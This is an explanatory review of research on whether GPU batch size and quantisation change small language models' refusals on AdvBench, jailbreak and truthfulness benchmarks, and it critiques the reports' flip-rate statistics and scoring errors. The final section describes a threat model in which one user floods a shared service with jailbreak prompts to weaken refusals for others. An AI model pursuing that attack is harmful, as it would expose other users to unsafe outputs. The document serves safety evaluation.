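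A flip rate for BBQ requires a label for each answer. The obvious label is the option the model picked: stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or "unknown". Any change among the three then counts as a flip. If the experimenter uses only two labels, one for answers that follow the stereotype and one for answers that avoid it, a change from "unknown" to the anti-stereotyped answer isn't counted, even though on an ambiguous question it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A flip rate based on two labels can therefore be lower than one based on three, but never higher.

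### The choice of baseline

All the reports use the prompt run alone (a batch size of 1) as the baseline, and this choice affects the number and direction of flips. If a model answers a prompt at a batch size of 1 and refuses it at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, this baseline gives five flips in the safe direction. With a batch size of 8 as the baseline, the same six replies would give one flip, in the unsafe direction.

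One unusual baseline reply can therefore produce several flips in the same direction, and these are not independent evidence about direction. Banterhearts Research Lab tested the 97 directional flips as independent coin tosses and reported a p-value of 0.000038. This overstates the certainty if some prompts flipped at several batch sizes, which is likely when a prompt is close to a tie. A better test would count each combination of model and prompt once, or account for repeated measurements.

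### What to divide by

When a study tests several batch sizes, the flip rate can be a share of prompts or of pairs. A pair compares one prompt's result under one condition with its baseline result. The reports mostly use pairs. In the fifteen-model study, 468 safety prompts at five batch sizes gave 2,340 pairs for each model. The first seven models had 104 flips in 16,380 pairs, or 0.63%.

This rate does not measure how many prompts were unstable. If 1,000 prompts are each tested at five batch sizes and there are 20 flips in total, the rate is 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4%, whether 4 prompts flipped every time or 20 prompts flipped once each. The share of prompts that flipped at least once is 0.4% in the first case and 2.0% in the second. For the seven models, the 104 flips came from between 28 and 104 combinations of model and prompt, because 28 combinations flipped at a batch size of 4. So between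 0.85% and 3.2% of combinations flipped at least once.

One prompt can produce several flips. When Chimeraforge corrected an error in the program that detects refusals, five apparent flips disappeared. All five came from a single AdvBench prompt run at different batch sizes.

The pair rate estimates how likely a prompt is to flip at one particular batch size. The share of prompts that ever flip suits a busy server, where the same request may run in batches of many sizes. Adding conditions can raise this share but never lower it, so two studies are comparable on this measure only if they tested the same number of conditions.

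The choice of prompts matters as much as how flips are counted. For its rerun, Chimeraforge chose 187 prompts partly because they had flipped before or had scored near 0.5. The safety flip rate was 1.68% on these prompts, against 0.51% on the full set. Because of this selection, the higher rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary traffic.

A third option is to divide the number of flips by the number of replies whose text changed at all, which shows how often a change in wording also changes the label. Banterhearts Research Lab reports such a figure for each model, but divides the flip rate on safety prompts by the share of changed replies across all prompts, including the knowledge questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, replies to safety prompts took about twelve times as long to generate as replies to knowledge questions. Longer replies have more chances to change, so the two sets probably changed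 at different rates. Across all prompts, the first seven models had 183 flips among 4,051 changed replies, or about 1 in 22.

### The flip ratio, and where TruthfulQA belongs

To see whether batching affects safety in particular, the reports divide the safety flip rate by the flip rate on the capability controls:

flip ratio = safety flip rate ÷ capability flip rate

A ratio above 1 means that safety labels changed more often than capability answers. The ratio is undefined if no capability answer flips, which happens often because flips are rare. This occurred in 10 of the 35 combinations of model and batch size for the first seven models of the fifteen-model study, where the report prints "inf", and in 10 of the 15 combinations in the local study's rerun, where Chimeraforge leaves a blank. Averaging the remaining ratios would be misleading because it would exclude the cases where only safety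 labels flipped.

Small counts make even a defined ratio unstable. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at a batch size of 4, 5 of 468 safety answers and 1 of 485 capability answers flipped, a ratio of 5.2. One more capability flip would have halved it. In the local study's rerun, 6 safety answers and no capability answers flipped at a batch size of 8. Adding half a flip to each count avoids division by zero and gives an odds ratio of 9.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 177. That is compatible with safety answers being less likely to flip than capability answers, or far more likely. The difference between the two rates is always defined and easier to interpret. Over the whole rerun it was 1.68% − 0.42% = 1.26 percentage points.

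The ratio also depends on whether TruthfulQA counts as a safety benchmark, as in the technical reports, or a capability benchmark, as in the appendix of Kadadekar's paper. The appendix appears to describe the calculation wrongly, because the paper's main text names only MMLU and ARC-Challenge as capability controls and repeats the technical reports' rerun figures of 1.68% and 0.42%.

The choice has a large effect because TruthfulQA had the highest flip rate of the six test sets in both studies. Recalculating the ratio from the counts for each test set gives:

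| TruthfulQA counted as | Local study's rerun | First seven models of the fifteen-model study |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| neither | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| capability | 1.2 | 0.6 |

For the seven models, the finding that safety labels flipped more often than capability labels depends on counting TruthfulQA as safety. Without TruthfulQA, the safety flip rate is 0.39% and the capability flip rate is 0.47%. In the local study, the ratio stays above 1 throughout, but most of the apparent gap disappears if TruthfulQA is counted as capability. Kadadekar's main result for all fifteen models, a ratio of 0.94, also counts TruthfulQA as safety. The report breaks down flips by test set only for the first seven models, so the effect of this choice on the 0.94 ratio is unknown.

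## How is a real flip told from noise and scoring error?

A label can change between two runs because batching changed the model's reply, because the server's replies vary even under fixed settings, or because the scorer gives different labels to two replies that mean the same thing. Real flips are so rare that a small error rate in the server or the scorer can produce more apparent flips than batching does.

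### The paired protocol

Kadadekar's protocol compares responses to the same prompt under two conditions, so a hard prompt cannot make one condition look worse. The procedure below follows this protocol but adds an identity control and blind reading by people.

1. Fix the prompts, the weights, the number format and the software, and use greedy decoding. This rules out changes in the input and random draws.
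2. Run every prompt alone, as the baseline.
3. Run the baseline again, as an identity control. Any flips here are noise, because nothing has changed.
4. Run every prompt under the changed condition, such as a batch of eight, and check the server's records to confirm that the batch formed. Otherwise, a finding of no effect may only mean that the server never applied the condition.
5. Run the capability controls in the same way, so that a general disturbance is not mistaken for an effect on safety.
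6. Set aside the pairs of replies with identical text, which cannot be flips, and score the rest with the same program.
7. Have people read every pair whose label changed, without knowing which reply came from which condition. This removes flips that exist only in the scoring.

Chimeraforge reports no identity control for the local study. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) states that the same batch size always gives the same output on the same hardware, but gives no counts. This is plausible, since Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips when they repeated their baseline. But the lab also mentions differences of up to 5 percentage points between runs in the project's earlier tests, and Chimeraforge notes that it did not set an option that makes Nvidia's matrix library repeatable. An identity control would show whether variation between runs affects the results.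 If 5 labels in 1,000 changed on a plain repeat and 14 changed in a batch, batching would account for only about 9 of the 14.

Step 4 is hard under continuous batching because the server decides which requests to compute together. In the composition study, the lab could confirm the intended batch for only 22.1% of the observations it checked. For the local study, Kadadekar cites 99.4% agreement between requests sent at the same moment and prompts sent as one list. High agreement is weak evidence when flips are rare. If each method flipped a different 1% of labels, the two would still agree on 98%. The number of prompts that flipped under both methods would be more informative.

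The capability controls are also an imperfect match for the safety questions. In the local study's rerun, safety replies took roughly three to five times as long to generate as answers to knowledge questions, so they had more tokens that could flip. They are also harder to score, because a program can recognise an answer letter more reliably than a refusal. Both differences would raise the safety flip rate even if batching had no particular effect on safety. Harmless questions that need long answers would be a closer match.

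### The missed apostrophes

The project's refusal detector has about 15 text patterns. Those with contractions, such as "I can't", used a straight apostrophe ('), but models sometimes write a curly one (’). The detector counted those refusals as compliance. A refusal could therefore seem to turn into compliance when only the punctuation had changed.

Chimeraforge corrected the detector so that it converts curly quotation marks and apostrophes to straight ones before searching. It then rescored the safety replies whose labels had changed in the original local study:

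| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent flips | 49 | 44 |
| Unsafe direction | 31 | 26 |
| Safe direction | 18 | 18 |
| Unsafe share | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| p-value for the direction | 0.085 | 0.29 |

The five false flips all came from one AdvBench prompt and had been counted as unsafe. After the correction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time if each flip were equally likely to go either way (p ≈ 0.29), so the 44 candidates are not good evidence that batching favours unsafe flips.

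Chimeraforge updated the totals but not the breakdowns by model, test set and type of change, which each still add up to 49. The table by test set shows five AdvBench flips, all unsafe, and these must be the five false ones. The corrected count for AdvBench is therefore zero, but Chimeraforge still describes AdvBench as having the strongest unsafe bias.

The same oversight affects the only breakdown by question type that Chimeraforge calls significant. Chimeraforge reports that 13 of 17 flips on AdvBench and jailbreak prompts were unsafe (p = 0.049). Without the five false flips, 8 of 12 were unsafe (p = 0.39).

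### The human review

The detector can still make other errors after one is fixed. Banterhearts Research Lab later had one person compare a prompt's baseline reply with its reply under another condition in 63 cases. The reader judged 17 (27%) to be real changes in behaviour and 46 (73%) to be scoring errors. In the lab's example of a real change, the model refuses when the prompt runs alone but begins "Sure, here's a general overview" in a batch of eight. In an example of a scoring error, "I cannot assist with that" becomes "I must decline this request", and the detector counts only one of them as a refusal.

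Kadadekar uses this review to reduce the flip rate from 0.51% to about 0.16%, but 27% of 0.51% is 0.14%. The 0.16% matches 27% of 0.6%, the rounded rate in the lab's concluding report. The main sweep had 7,020 pairs, from three models answering 468 safety prompts at five batch sizes. It had 41 apparent flips (0.58%) before the apostrophe correction and 36 (0.51%) after it. The lab therefore seems to have applied the human correction to a rate that still included the five false flips.

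The difference between 0.14% and 0.16% is small compared with the other uncertainties. Banterhearts Research Lab gives a range of 0.10% to 0.24%, which allows for chance in a sample of 63 but not for mistakes by the reader. Multiplying by 27% also assumes that real changes were as common among the flips in the main sweep as among the 63 rows. If all 17 real changes came from the main sweep, the rate would be 17 ÷ 7,020, or 0.24%.

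The lab also doesn't make clear which rows the person read. It first describes a review of the 44 remaining candidates, then gives results for 63 rows without explaining the other 19. It labels all 46 scoring errors "rephrased refusal", but 32 of the 44 candidates came from TruthfulQA and BBQ, where the model's task is to answer a question. The lab doesn't report the direction of the 17 real changes either. Its table headed "Among genuine changes" lists 26 unsafe and 18 safe, which are the counts for the 44 candidates.

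In the local study's main comparison, 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels changed. Human correction lowers the safety rate to about 0.14%, which removes the gap, but nobody reports reading the capability flips. Some of those might also be scoring errors, although this is less likely when the scorer only has to find a letter.

The review could find false flips but not missed ones. If a reply changed from a refusal to partial help and the detector gave both versions the same label, nobody would have read it. There could be many such cases, because about 6% to 10% of replies in the original study changed their text under batching, while only 0.51% of safety pairs changed label. The 0.16% could therefore be too low. Reading a random sample of pairs whose text changed but whose label didn't would show how many flips the detector missed.

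Chimeraforge also used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge some of the replies. At a batch size of 1, the judge and the detector agreed on 66.7% of 165 replies. Chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.10. This much disagreement makes the absolute refusal rates unreliable. It affects a paired comparison less, because a scorer that follows fixed rules gives identical replies the same label, even if the label is wrong.

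The review needs at least two readers who work separately and do not know the conditions. Kadadekar describes hiding the condition from the model that judged the composition study, but does not mention hiding it from the person who read the 63 rows. Banterhearts Research Lab lists another 757 rows from the local study and 263 from the fifteen-model study as awaiting review.

### Testing the direction of flips

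If the identity control has no changes and a changed reply recurs on every rerun, one flip is enough to show that batching can change the label for that prompt. Determining whether unsafe flips outnumber safe ones in general requires a statistical test.

For b unsafe flips and c safe ones (the discordant pairs), McNemar's statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), and a larger value means a more uneven split. Its p-value relies on an approximation that is poor when there are few flips. The exact binomial test instead treats each flip as a coin toss and calculates the p-value directly. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 prompts.

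| Unsafe flips | Safe flips | McNemar statistic | McNemar p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 2 | 7.14 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.025 | 0.063 |

A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant. In the last row, McNemar's approximation gives a p-value below 0.05 and the exact test does not, so the exact test is the better choice for data this sparse. Neither test measures how common flips are. A model with 250 flips in each direction would have a p-value of 1, even though half of its 1,000 labels had changed.

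### Ruling out a large change

A high p-value does not show that two conditions are the same, since the study may have been too small to find a difference. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a chosen margin. The conditions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the net change lies within that margin.

With 12 unsafe and 2 safe flips in 1,000 prompts, the refusal rate falls by a net 1.0 percentage point, and the 90% interval for the change runs from about −1.6 to −0.4. This interval lies within the project's margin of 3 points in either direction, so the result passes the equivalence test. The exact test still finds a significant difference, because the change is real but smaller than the margin. The margin sets the limit for what counts as negligible, and a 3-point drop would mean 30 extra harmful answers for every 1,000 harmful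 requests.

Chimeraforge misapplies this equivalence test to the rerun. It states that every batch size passes because the safety and capability flip rates differ by only 1.26 points. But equivalence between batch sizes depends on the change in the average safety score, and the confidence interval for that change, not only the estimate, must lie inside the margin.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a study would usually find, typically in 80% of repetitions. For the net change in paired data, it is roughly:

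2.8 × √(flip rate ÷ number of pairs)

With 1,000 pairs and a flip rate of 1.4%, the smallest detectable change in refusal rate is about 1 percentage point. It would be 5.7 points if the experimenter ignored the pairing and treated the runs as two separate groups with refusal rates near 70%. Pairing helps because most prompts get the same label both times and add no noise to the comparison. Banterhearts Research Lab bases its listed detection limits on a test for separate groups, so its paired tests may detect smaller changes than those limits.

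### Many tests and repeated prompts

A study that tests several models at several batch sizes can produce low p-values by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

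None of the 20 comparisons in Chimeraforge is significant after this correction. The lowest p-value is 0.0332, for the difference between safety and capability flips at a batch size of 8, which is far above the corrected threshold of 0.0025. Chimeraforge nevertheless reports this difference as significant after the correction.

Flips of the same prompt at several batch sizes are not independent, so counting them separately can make weak evidence look strong. This applies to the 97 directional flips in the fifteen-model study. Suppose a model is nearly tied between refusing and answering on each of two prompts, and it refuses both when they run alone but answers both at all five larger batch sizes. A test that treats these ten unsafe flips as ten coin tosses gives a p-value of 0.002. Counting each prompt once leaves two unsafe flips and a p-value of 0.5. Chimeraforge reports ten unsafe flips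 out of ten for the smallest Llama model, also with a p-value of 0.002, but does not state how many prompts they came from. It also does not identify which model produced the five false flips, so they could be half of these ten.

One solution is to give each prompt a single direction, such as the one in which it flipped most often. Another is to calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's results from all batch sizes together.

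### How many prompts a test needs

If 0.16% of prompts flip, the chance of seeing at least one flip among n different prompts is 1 − 0.9984ⁿ. A 95% chance requires ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9984), or about 1,870 prompts. The 100 AdvBench prompts would have a 15% chance of showing a flip, and all 468 safety prompts would have a 53% chance. If a model shows no flips on the 468 prompts, its true flip rate could still be as high as 0.64%, at 95% confidence.

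Testing whether flips tend to go in one direction takes more prompts. Even if every flip is from safe to unsafe, the exact test needs six flips to reach a p-value below 0.05. At a flip rate of 0.16%, an experimenter would need about 3,750 prompts to expect six.

### Noise from sampling

Sampling is a much larger source of variation in services that use it to generate replies. If a model refuses a prompt in 90% of runs, two runs under identical conditions will get different labels 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

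In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much replies to the same harmful prompt vary in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 prompts 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that determine the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Other language models labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies.

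These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.16% because they count prompts that changed at least once in 20 runs, include changes to or from partial help, and combine results from different temperatures.

Larsen also estimated how reliable a single reply is. One randomly chosen reply matched the majority label of the 20 replies 92.4% of the time. The majority label of three replies matched it 95.0% of the time, and that of ten replies 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt. The study calls the majority label of the 20 replies the ground truth, but that label comes from the same replies and the same judge, so the percentages measure consistency. A judge that mislabelled a prompt the same way all 20 times would score 100% on it.

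The choice of judge affected the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts received more than one label when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the replies, compared with 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same replies. Across about 35,000 replies from two models, the Llama judge labelled 940 (2.7%) as refusals that Claude labelled as full compliance. That share is many times the corrected flip rate for batching.

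At temperature 0, the seed should make no difference, so Larsen's five runs there serve as an identity control, but labels still varied for 9.5% of prompts. Larsen suggests that rounding differences on the GPU may have caused this. Batching may also have contributed, since the study used vLLM to generate replies in batches, but it doesn't report batch sizes. The judge may also have given different labels to slightly different wordings. Separating these causes would require comparing the replies' text and controlling batch size.

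Repeating each prompt three times makes its majority label more stable, but does little to help detect an effect as small as that of batching. Suppose sampling alone changes 10% of paired labels, and batching lowers the refusal rate by 0.16 percentage points. By the formula for the minimum detectable effect, a study would need about 306,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

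## Does batch size change refusals?

Batch size does change refusals, but rarely. In both of Kadadekar's batch-size studies, fewer than 1% of safety labels changed when the full set of prompts ran in batches instead of one at a time. Where the reports break down these changes by test set, most were in truthfulness or bias scores, and refusals changed about as often as answers to ordinary knowledge questions. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 made little further difference.

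### The local study

Chimeraforge ran Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on a laptop GPU and scored 31,410 replies. The main sweep used batch sizes from 1 to 32. Smaller experiments varied the other prompts in the batch, sent prompts as one list, and tested compressed versions of the models under load.

In the main sweep, 0.51% of safety labels (36 of 7,020 pairs) and 0.14% of capability labels (about 10 of 7,275 pairs) flipped. If every flip were independent, chance alone would very rarely produce so uneven a split, but some of these flips probably came from the same prompts at different batch sizes. Overall, batching barely changed how often the models answered harmful requests, from 36.5% when the requests ran alone to 36.8% in batches.

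The rerun used 107 safety prompts and 80 capability prompts, chosen partly for their instability. It found flips in 27 of 1,605 safety pairs (1.68%) and 5 of 1,200 capability pairs (0.42%). The original sweep found more flips, 36 against 27. Chimeraforge says that the rerun confirms and amplifies the first result, but the rate rose because the rerun left out most of the stable prompts.

The selection also favoured safety flips. A safety prompt could qualify by scoring near 0.5, but answers to MMLU and ARC-Challenge score 0 or 1. A capability prompt could therefore qualify only if it had flipped before, and few had, so most of the 80 were probably stable. The rerun's ratio of safety to capability flips, 4.0, is largely the original ratio of 3.7 measured again on the same models.

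The rerun does show that the flips are repeatable. For two of the models at batch sizes of 4 and 8, Chimeraforge tested the same prompts both as separate requests sent together and as one list. The first method produced 9 flips and the second 15. The published agreement rates imply that the methods disagreed in 10 cases, so (9 + 15 − 10) ÷ 2 = 7 flips must have occurred under both. Random noise would almost never produce this much overlap among 748 pairs. This is good evidence that batching changed the replies, but it doesn't show that the labels were right, because the scorer would make the same mistakes both times.

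### Which answers flipped

Few of the flips in the per-test figures involved refusing. The table covers the rerun and the first seven models of the fifteen-model study, because Banterhearts Research Lab published no breakdown for the other eight.

| Test set | Local study's rerun | First seven models |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0 of 390 | 12 of 3,500 (0.34%) |
| Jailbreak prompts | 5 of 435 (1.1%) | 33 of 4,200 (0.79%) |
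| TruthfulQA | 12 of 390 (3.1%) | 47 of 1,750 (2.7%) |
| BBQ | 10 of 390 (2.6%) | 12 of 6,930 (0.17%) |
| MMLU | 5 of 600 (0.8%) | 47 of 9,975 (0.47%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 of 600 | 32 of 7,000 (0.46%) |

Chimeraforge labels 16 of the rerun's flips "refusal to compliance" and 6 the reverse. It concludes that batching systematically weakens refusal, but at most 5 of those 22 flips can involve a refusal. Even if all 22 did, an exact test of the 16-to-6 split would give a p-value of 0.052.

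AdvBench and the jailbreak prompts together had a refusal flip rate of 0.61% (5 of 825) in the rerun, compared with 0.42% for the capability questions. In the first seven models, the rates were 0.58% (45 of 7,700) and 0.47%. Differences this small could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2 for the seven models, even if every flip were independent).

The one comparison between safety and capability flips that Chimeraforge calls significant does not survive the Holm correction.

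TruthfulQA made up 11% of the seven models' safety prompts but accounted for 45% of their safety flips. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests that models are close to the line between a true and a false answer on questions built around popular errors. The scorer may also contribute, since a change of wording could change a fractional score even when the model's claim stays the same.

Responses to openly harmful requests were much more stable. AdvBench produced no flips in the rerun and none in the original study after the apostrophe correction, which suggests that these three models refuse such requests by a wide margin. Jailbreak prompts produced more flips, perhaps because disguising a request brings a model closer to answering.

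### The fifteen-model study

Banterhearts Research Lab repeated the sweep on a larger GPU with seven models, including the three from the local study, and then added eight more. Across all fifteen models, 0.75% of safety labels and 0.80% of capability labels flipped, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.94. The ratio was 1.36 for the first seven models and 0.78 for the other eight.

The larger study reproduced the local study's result in the three models that the local study had tested. Those models had 44 safety flips in 7,020 pairs (0.63%) and 14 capability flips in 7,275 (0.19%), a ratio of 3.3, close to the original 3.7. Under this test, the skew towards safety appears in those three models but not in the others.

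Reply length may explain much of the difference, since the capability controls did not match it. The table orders the first seven models by how long they took, on average, to generate a safety reply compared with an answer to a capability question.

| Model | Safety reply time ÷ capability reply time | Safety flips | Capability flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.9 | 23 | 2 |
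| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.4 | 11 | 3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.7 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 10 | 9 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 1.8 | 9 | 5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.7 | 26 | 45 |

The three models with the longest safety replies, relative to their other answers, had 50 safety flips and 8 capability flips. The next three had 28 safety flips and 26 capability flips. Phi-3.5-mini, which tends to explain its multiple-choice answers at length, was the only model that took longer on capability questions than on safety ones, and its capability answers flipped more than its safety answers. Seven models are too few to be sure, and time is only a rough measure of length. But the pattern is consistent with a general disturbance that affects longer replies more and isn't specific to refusals.

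A program scored all of these replies, and Banterhearts Research Lab reports no human check. A person who read flips from the local study found that 73% were scoring errors. If the same share were errors here, the safety flip rate would fall from 0.75% to about 0.2%. The capability rate would probably fall less, because an answer letter is easier to recognise, and the ratio would then be well below 1.

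### Batch sizes from 2 to 32

The first seven models had 19 safety flips at every batch size except 4, where they had 28. The share of replies with any change in wording stayed between 12.0% and 12.3% throughout. This agrees with Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's finding that the typical shift in a model's scores hardly grew with batch size.

Chimeraforge reports that flips escalated with batch size in the rerun, where Qwen2.5-1.5B had 1 flip at a batch size of 2 and 4 at 32. In the larger study, the same model had 4 flips at a batch size of 2, 5 at each of the next three sizes, and 4 at 32, so the rise in the rerun was probably chance. There is no sign of a batch size below which batching has no effect, or one above which refusals start to collapse.

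### Why the direction reversed

In the local study, 26 flips went in the unsafe direction and 18 in the safe direction after the apostrophe correction. In the larger study, 159 flips went in the safe direction and 81 in the unsafe direction. Those published counts include three larger models that are not among the fifteen. Without them, the counts are 144 safe and 76 unsafe. Many of these flips are again changes in truthfulness or bias scores.

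The reversal is clearest in the models that both studies tested, which had 36 safe and 7 unsafe flips in the larger study. Llama 3.2 1B had ten flips in the local study, all unsafe, though some may be scoring errors. In the larger study it had eleven, all safe.

Banterhearts Research Lab suggests that the GPU or the random seed might be responsible. The seed is an unlikely cause, because greedy decoding involves no random draws, and the lab writes in its reproducibility notes that the seed doesn't control the order of addition. The GPU is more plausible. The larger study used a Blackwell GPU, while the local study used an A100 according to the lab, or a laptop RTX 4080 according to Chimeraforge. The lab also says that the two sets of prompts overlap but aren't identical.

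A change of GPU could reverse the direction of the flips without making batching safer or more dangerous. When a model is almost evenly split between refusing and answering, rounding decides its baseline reply, and one unusual baseline reply can count as up to five flips in the same direction. If the model refuses a prompt run alone on one GPU and answers it on another, that prompt can add unsafe flips to one study and safe flips to the other. A handful of such prompts would be enough to make either study's total lopsided. This has not been tested, but it would explain why one small model could go from all unsafe flips to all safe flips.

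The lab also suggests reasons why flips might really lean towards safety, such as training that makes models refuse when they are uncertain. Those explanations would have to account for Qwen2.5-3B, which had 10 unsafe flips and 6 safe ones in the same study. Neither study gives good reason to expect batching to make refusals more likely or less likely.

### What predicts which models are fragile

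Safety flip rates ranged from 0.00% for TinyLlama 1.1B to 2.39% for Phi-2. Four of the fifteen models (Phi-2, SmolLM3-3B, a distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-3.5-mini) accounted for more than half of the safety flips.

**Alignment method** is the kind of training that taught a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The lab sorted the models into four groups: reinforcement learning from human feedback, supervised training on example replies, direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse replies), and distillation from a larger model. An early analysis of the first seven models found a difference between the groups (p = 0.008). However, three groups contained only one model each, and the test treated thousands of replies from the same model as independent.

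With at least three models in each group and each model counted once, the difference disappeared (p = 0.942). The group averages ranged from 0.64% to 0.92%, while the supervised group alone included both TinyLlama and Phi-2. Fifteen models are too few to rule out a modest effect, so Kadadekar reports no detectable link rather than no link.

**How often the text changes.** The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was the share of its replies that changed at all under batching, with a correlation of 0.909 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.97). Batching changed 42.9% of Phi-2's replies but only 2.1% of those from a version of OLMo 2 1B, which had a safety flip rate of 0.17%.

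Part of this correlation is built in, because a label cannot flip unless the text does. For any set of prompts:

flip rate = share of replies whose text changed × share of changed replies whose label flipped

If exactly one in twenty changed replies flips its label in every model, then models that change 5%, 10% and 40% of their replies have flip rates of 0.25%, 0.5% and 2%. The two rates correlate perfectly, although no model's refusals are weaker than another's. The high correlation in the study means that the models differed much more in how often their text changed than in how often a change flipped the label.

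The correlation also depends on a few very unstable models. Recalculated from the published figures for the first seven models, it is 0.66, but it falls to 0.12 without Phi-3.5-mini. Among the remaining six, StableLM 2 changed more of its replies than Qwen2.5-1.5B (13.3% compared with 9.4%) but had a lower flip rate (0.38% compared with 0.98%). Kadadekar reports that the correlation for all fifteen models stays at 0.79 or above when any one is removed, so it doesn't depend on a single model. Even so, the share of changed replies can help identify an unusually unstable model without being useful for ranking ordinary ones.

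Banterhearts Research Lab uses this result to predict that more than 1% of safety labels will flip when more than 15% of replies change. The prediction failed for the larger models in its own tests, where batching changed 16% to 17% of replies but flipped only 0.26% to 0.47% of safety labels. The lab acknowledges in its concluding report that nobody has validated the predictor outside the original set. Comparing texts is still an easy first check because it needs no refusal detector.

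A model that seldom refuses can have few unsafe flips. If it refuses only 5 of 120 jailbreak prompts, at most 5 refusals can turn into answers. SmolLM2-1.7B and StableLM 2 both had low flip rates, but neither could be called safe, because SmolLM2-1.7B refused only 0% to 8% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the technique, and StableLM 2 refused only 3% to 10%.

The lab first raised this concern and later dismissed it because the baseline refusal rate had almost no correlation with the flip rate across the fifteen models (r = 0.028). That comparison cannot settle the question because it counts flips in both directions, and a model that nearly always answers can still flip towards refusal. It also includes TruthfulQA and BBQ, which are not refusal tasks.

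The same caution applies to TinyLlama's count of zero flips. Batching changed 6.4% of its replies, slightly more than for Llama 3.2 1B, which had eleven flips. TinyLlama may have had few refusals that batching could change, or it may have had no near ties among the 468 prompts.

### Larger models

The three larger models were Mistral 7B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 and 14.8 billion parameters. Together they had a safety flip rate of 0.34% and a capability flip rate of 0.24%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the safety rate fell steadily with size:

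| Qwen2.5 model | Safety flip rate | Approximate flips in 2,340 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.98% | 23 |
| 3 billion | 0.68% | 16 |
| 7.6 billion | 0.47% | 11 |
| 14.8 billion | 0.30% | 7 |

Banterhearts Research Lab concludes that larger models are less fragile. The trend is encouraging, but it comes from one model family, with one model at each size. Across the fifteen smaller models, flip rates rose slightly with size, though not significantly. The lab also lost the raw files for the larger models when its online session disconnected. It recovered the results from the output saved in its notebook, but nobody can rescore those replies or check which prompts flipped.

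Both studies come from the same project and use the same test sets and the same kind of scoring program, so their agreement that flips are rare is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. All the models are small or medium-sized open models released by 2025. Kadadekar says his results should not be extended to very large models, systems that split one model across several GPUs, or services that sample their replies.

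### Compared with quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the local study, Chimeraforge tested the same three models at roughly 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight on 55 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.2% | 96.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 100% | 81.8% |
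| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.0% | 76.4% | 20.0% |

At 2 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 11 of the 55 prompts, down from 44 at 8 bits, so at least 60% of its labels flipped, compared with 0.98% when batching changed in the larger study. Chimeraforge ran each version with 1, 4 and 8 requests arriving at once, and the refusal rates did not change. The serving program, Ollama, probably handled the requests one at a time, so this part of the study provides no evidence about batching.

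The project gives two very different figures for how much larger the effect of quantisation is than that of batch size. Chimeraforge puts it at about 5 times, based on the typical spread of a prompt's scores across conditions. The concluding report puts it at about 100 times, based on safety drops of tens of percentage points for quantisation and flip rates of a few tenths of a percentage point for batch size. This second figure compares the worst cases for quantisation with an average for batch size, and a net change in safety with a flip rate. A like-for-like comparison would need flip rates for both on the same prompts.

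The gap is also much smaller at 4 bits, a more common setting. Going from 8 bits to 4 changed refusals by only one or two prompts out of 55, and Llama 3.2 3B refused more often at 4 bits. Fifty-five prompts are too few to show whether 4-bit quantisation affects refusals more than batching does. Kadadekar recommends testing quantisation first and then batching, which is sensible for anyone considering 2-bit weights.

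## Does it matter which requests share the batch?

If jailbreak prompts weakened refusals in other requests in the same batch, any user could make a shared service less safe for others by flooding it with jailbreaks, without seeing or changing other users' prompts. Kadadekar's project tested for this effect in two experiments on three small dense models. Refusal rates barely depended on what the neighbouring requests contained. However, neither experiment rules out a small effect, and in the larger one, the requests meant to share a batch may often not have done so.

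### The neighbour test in the local study

*Batch Inference Safety Under Non-Determinism* (Technical Report 138 v2, 2026) describes a short test, part of the local study's rerun, of whether the other prompts in a batch affect a model's safety score. Each model answered 107 safety prompts alone, beside benign prompts, beside adversarial prompts and beside other safety prompts. No difference from the solo run was significant. The largest was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose average safety score fell from 70.1% alone to 68.2% beside other safety prompts. Beside adversarial prompts, the score fell by 0.9 percentage points in two models and rose by 1.4 in the third.

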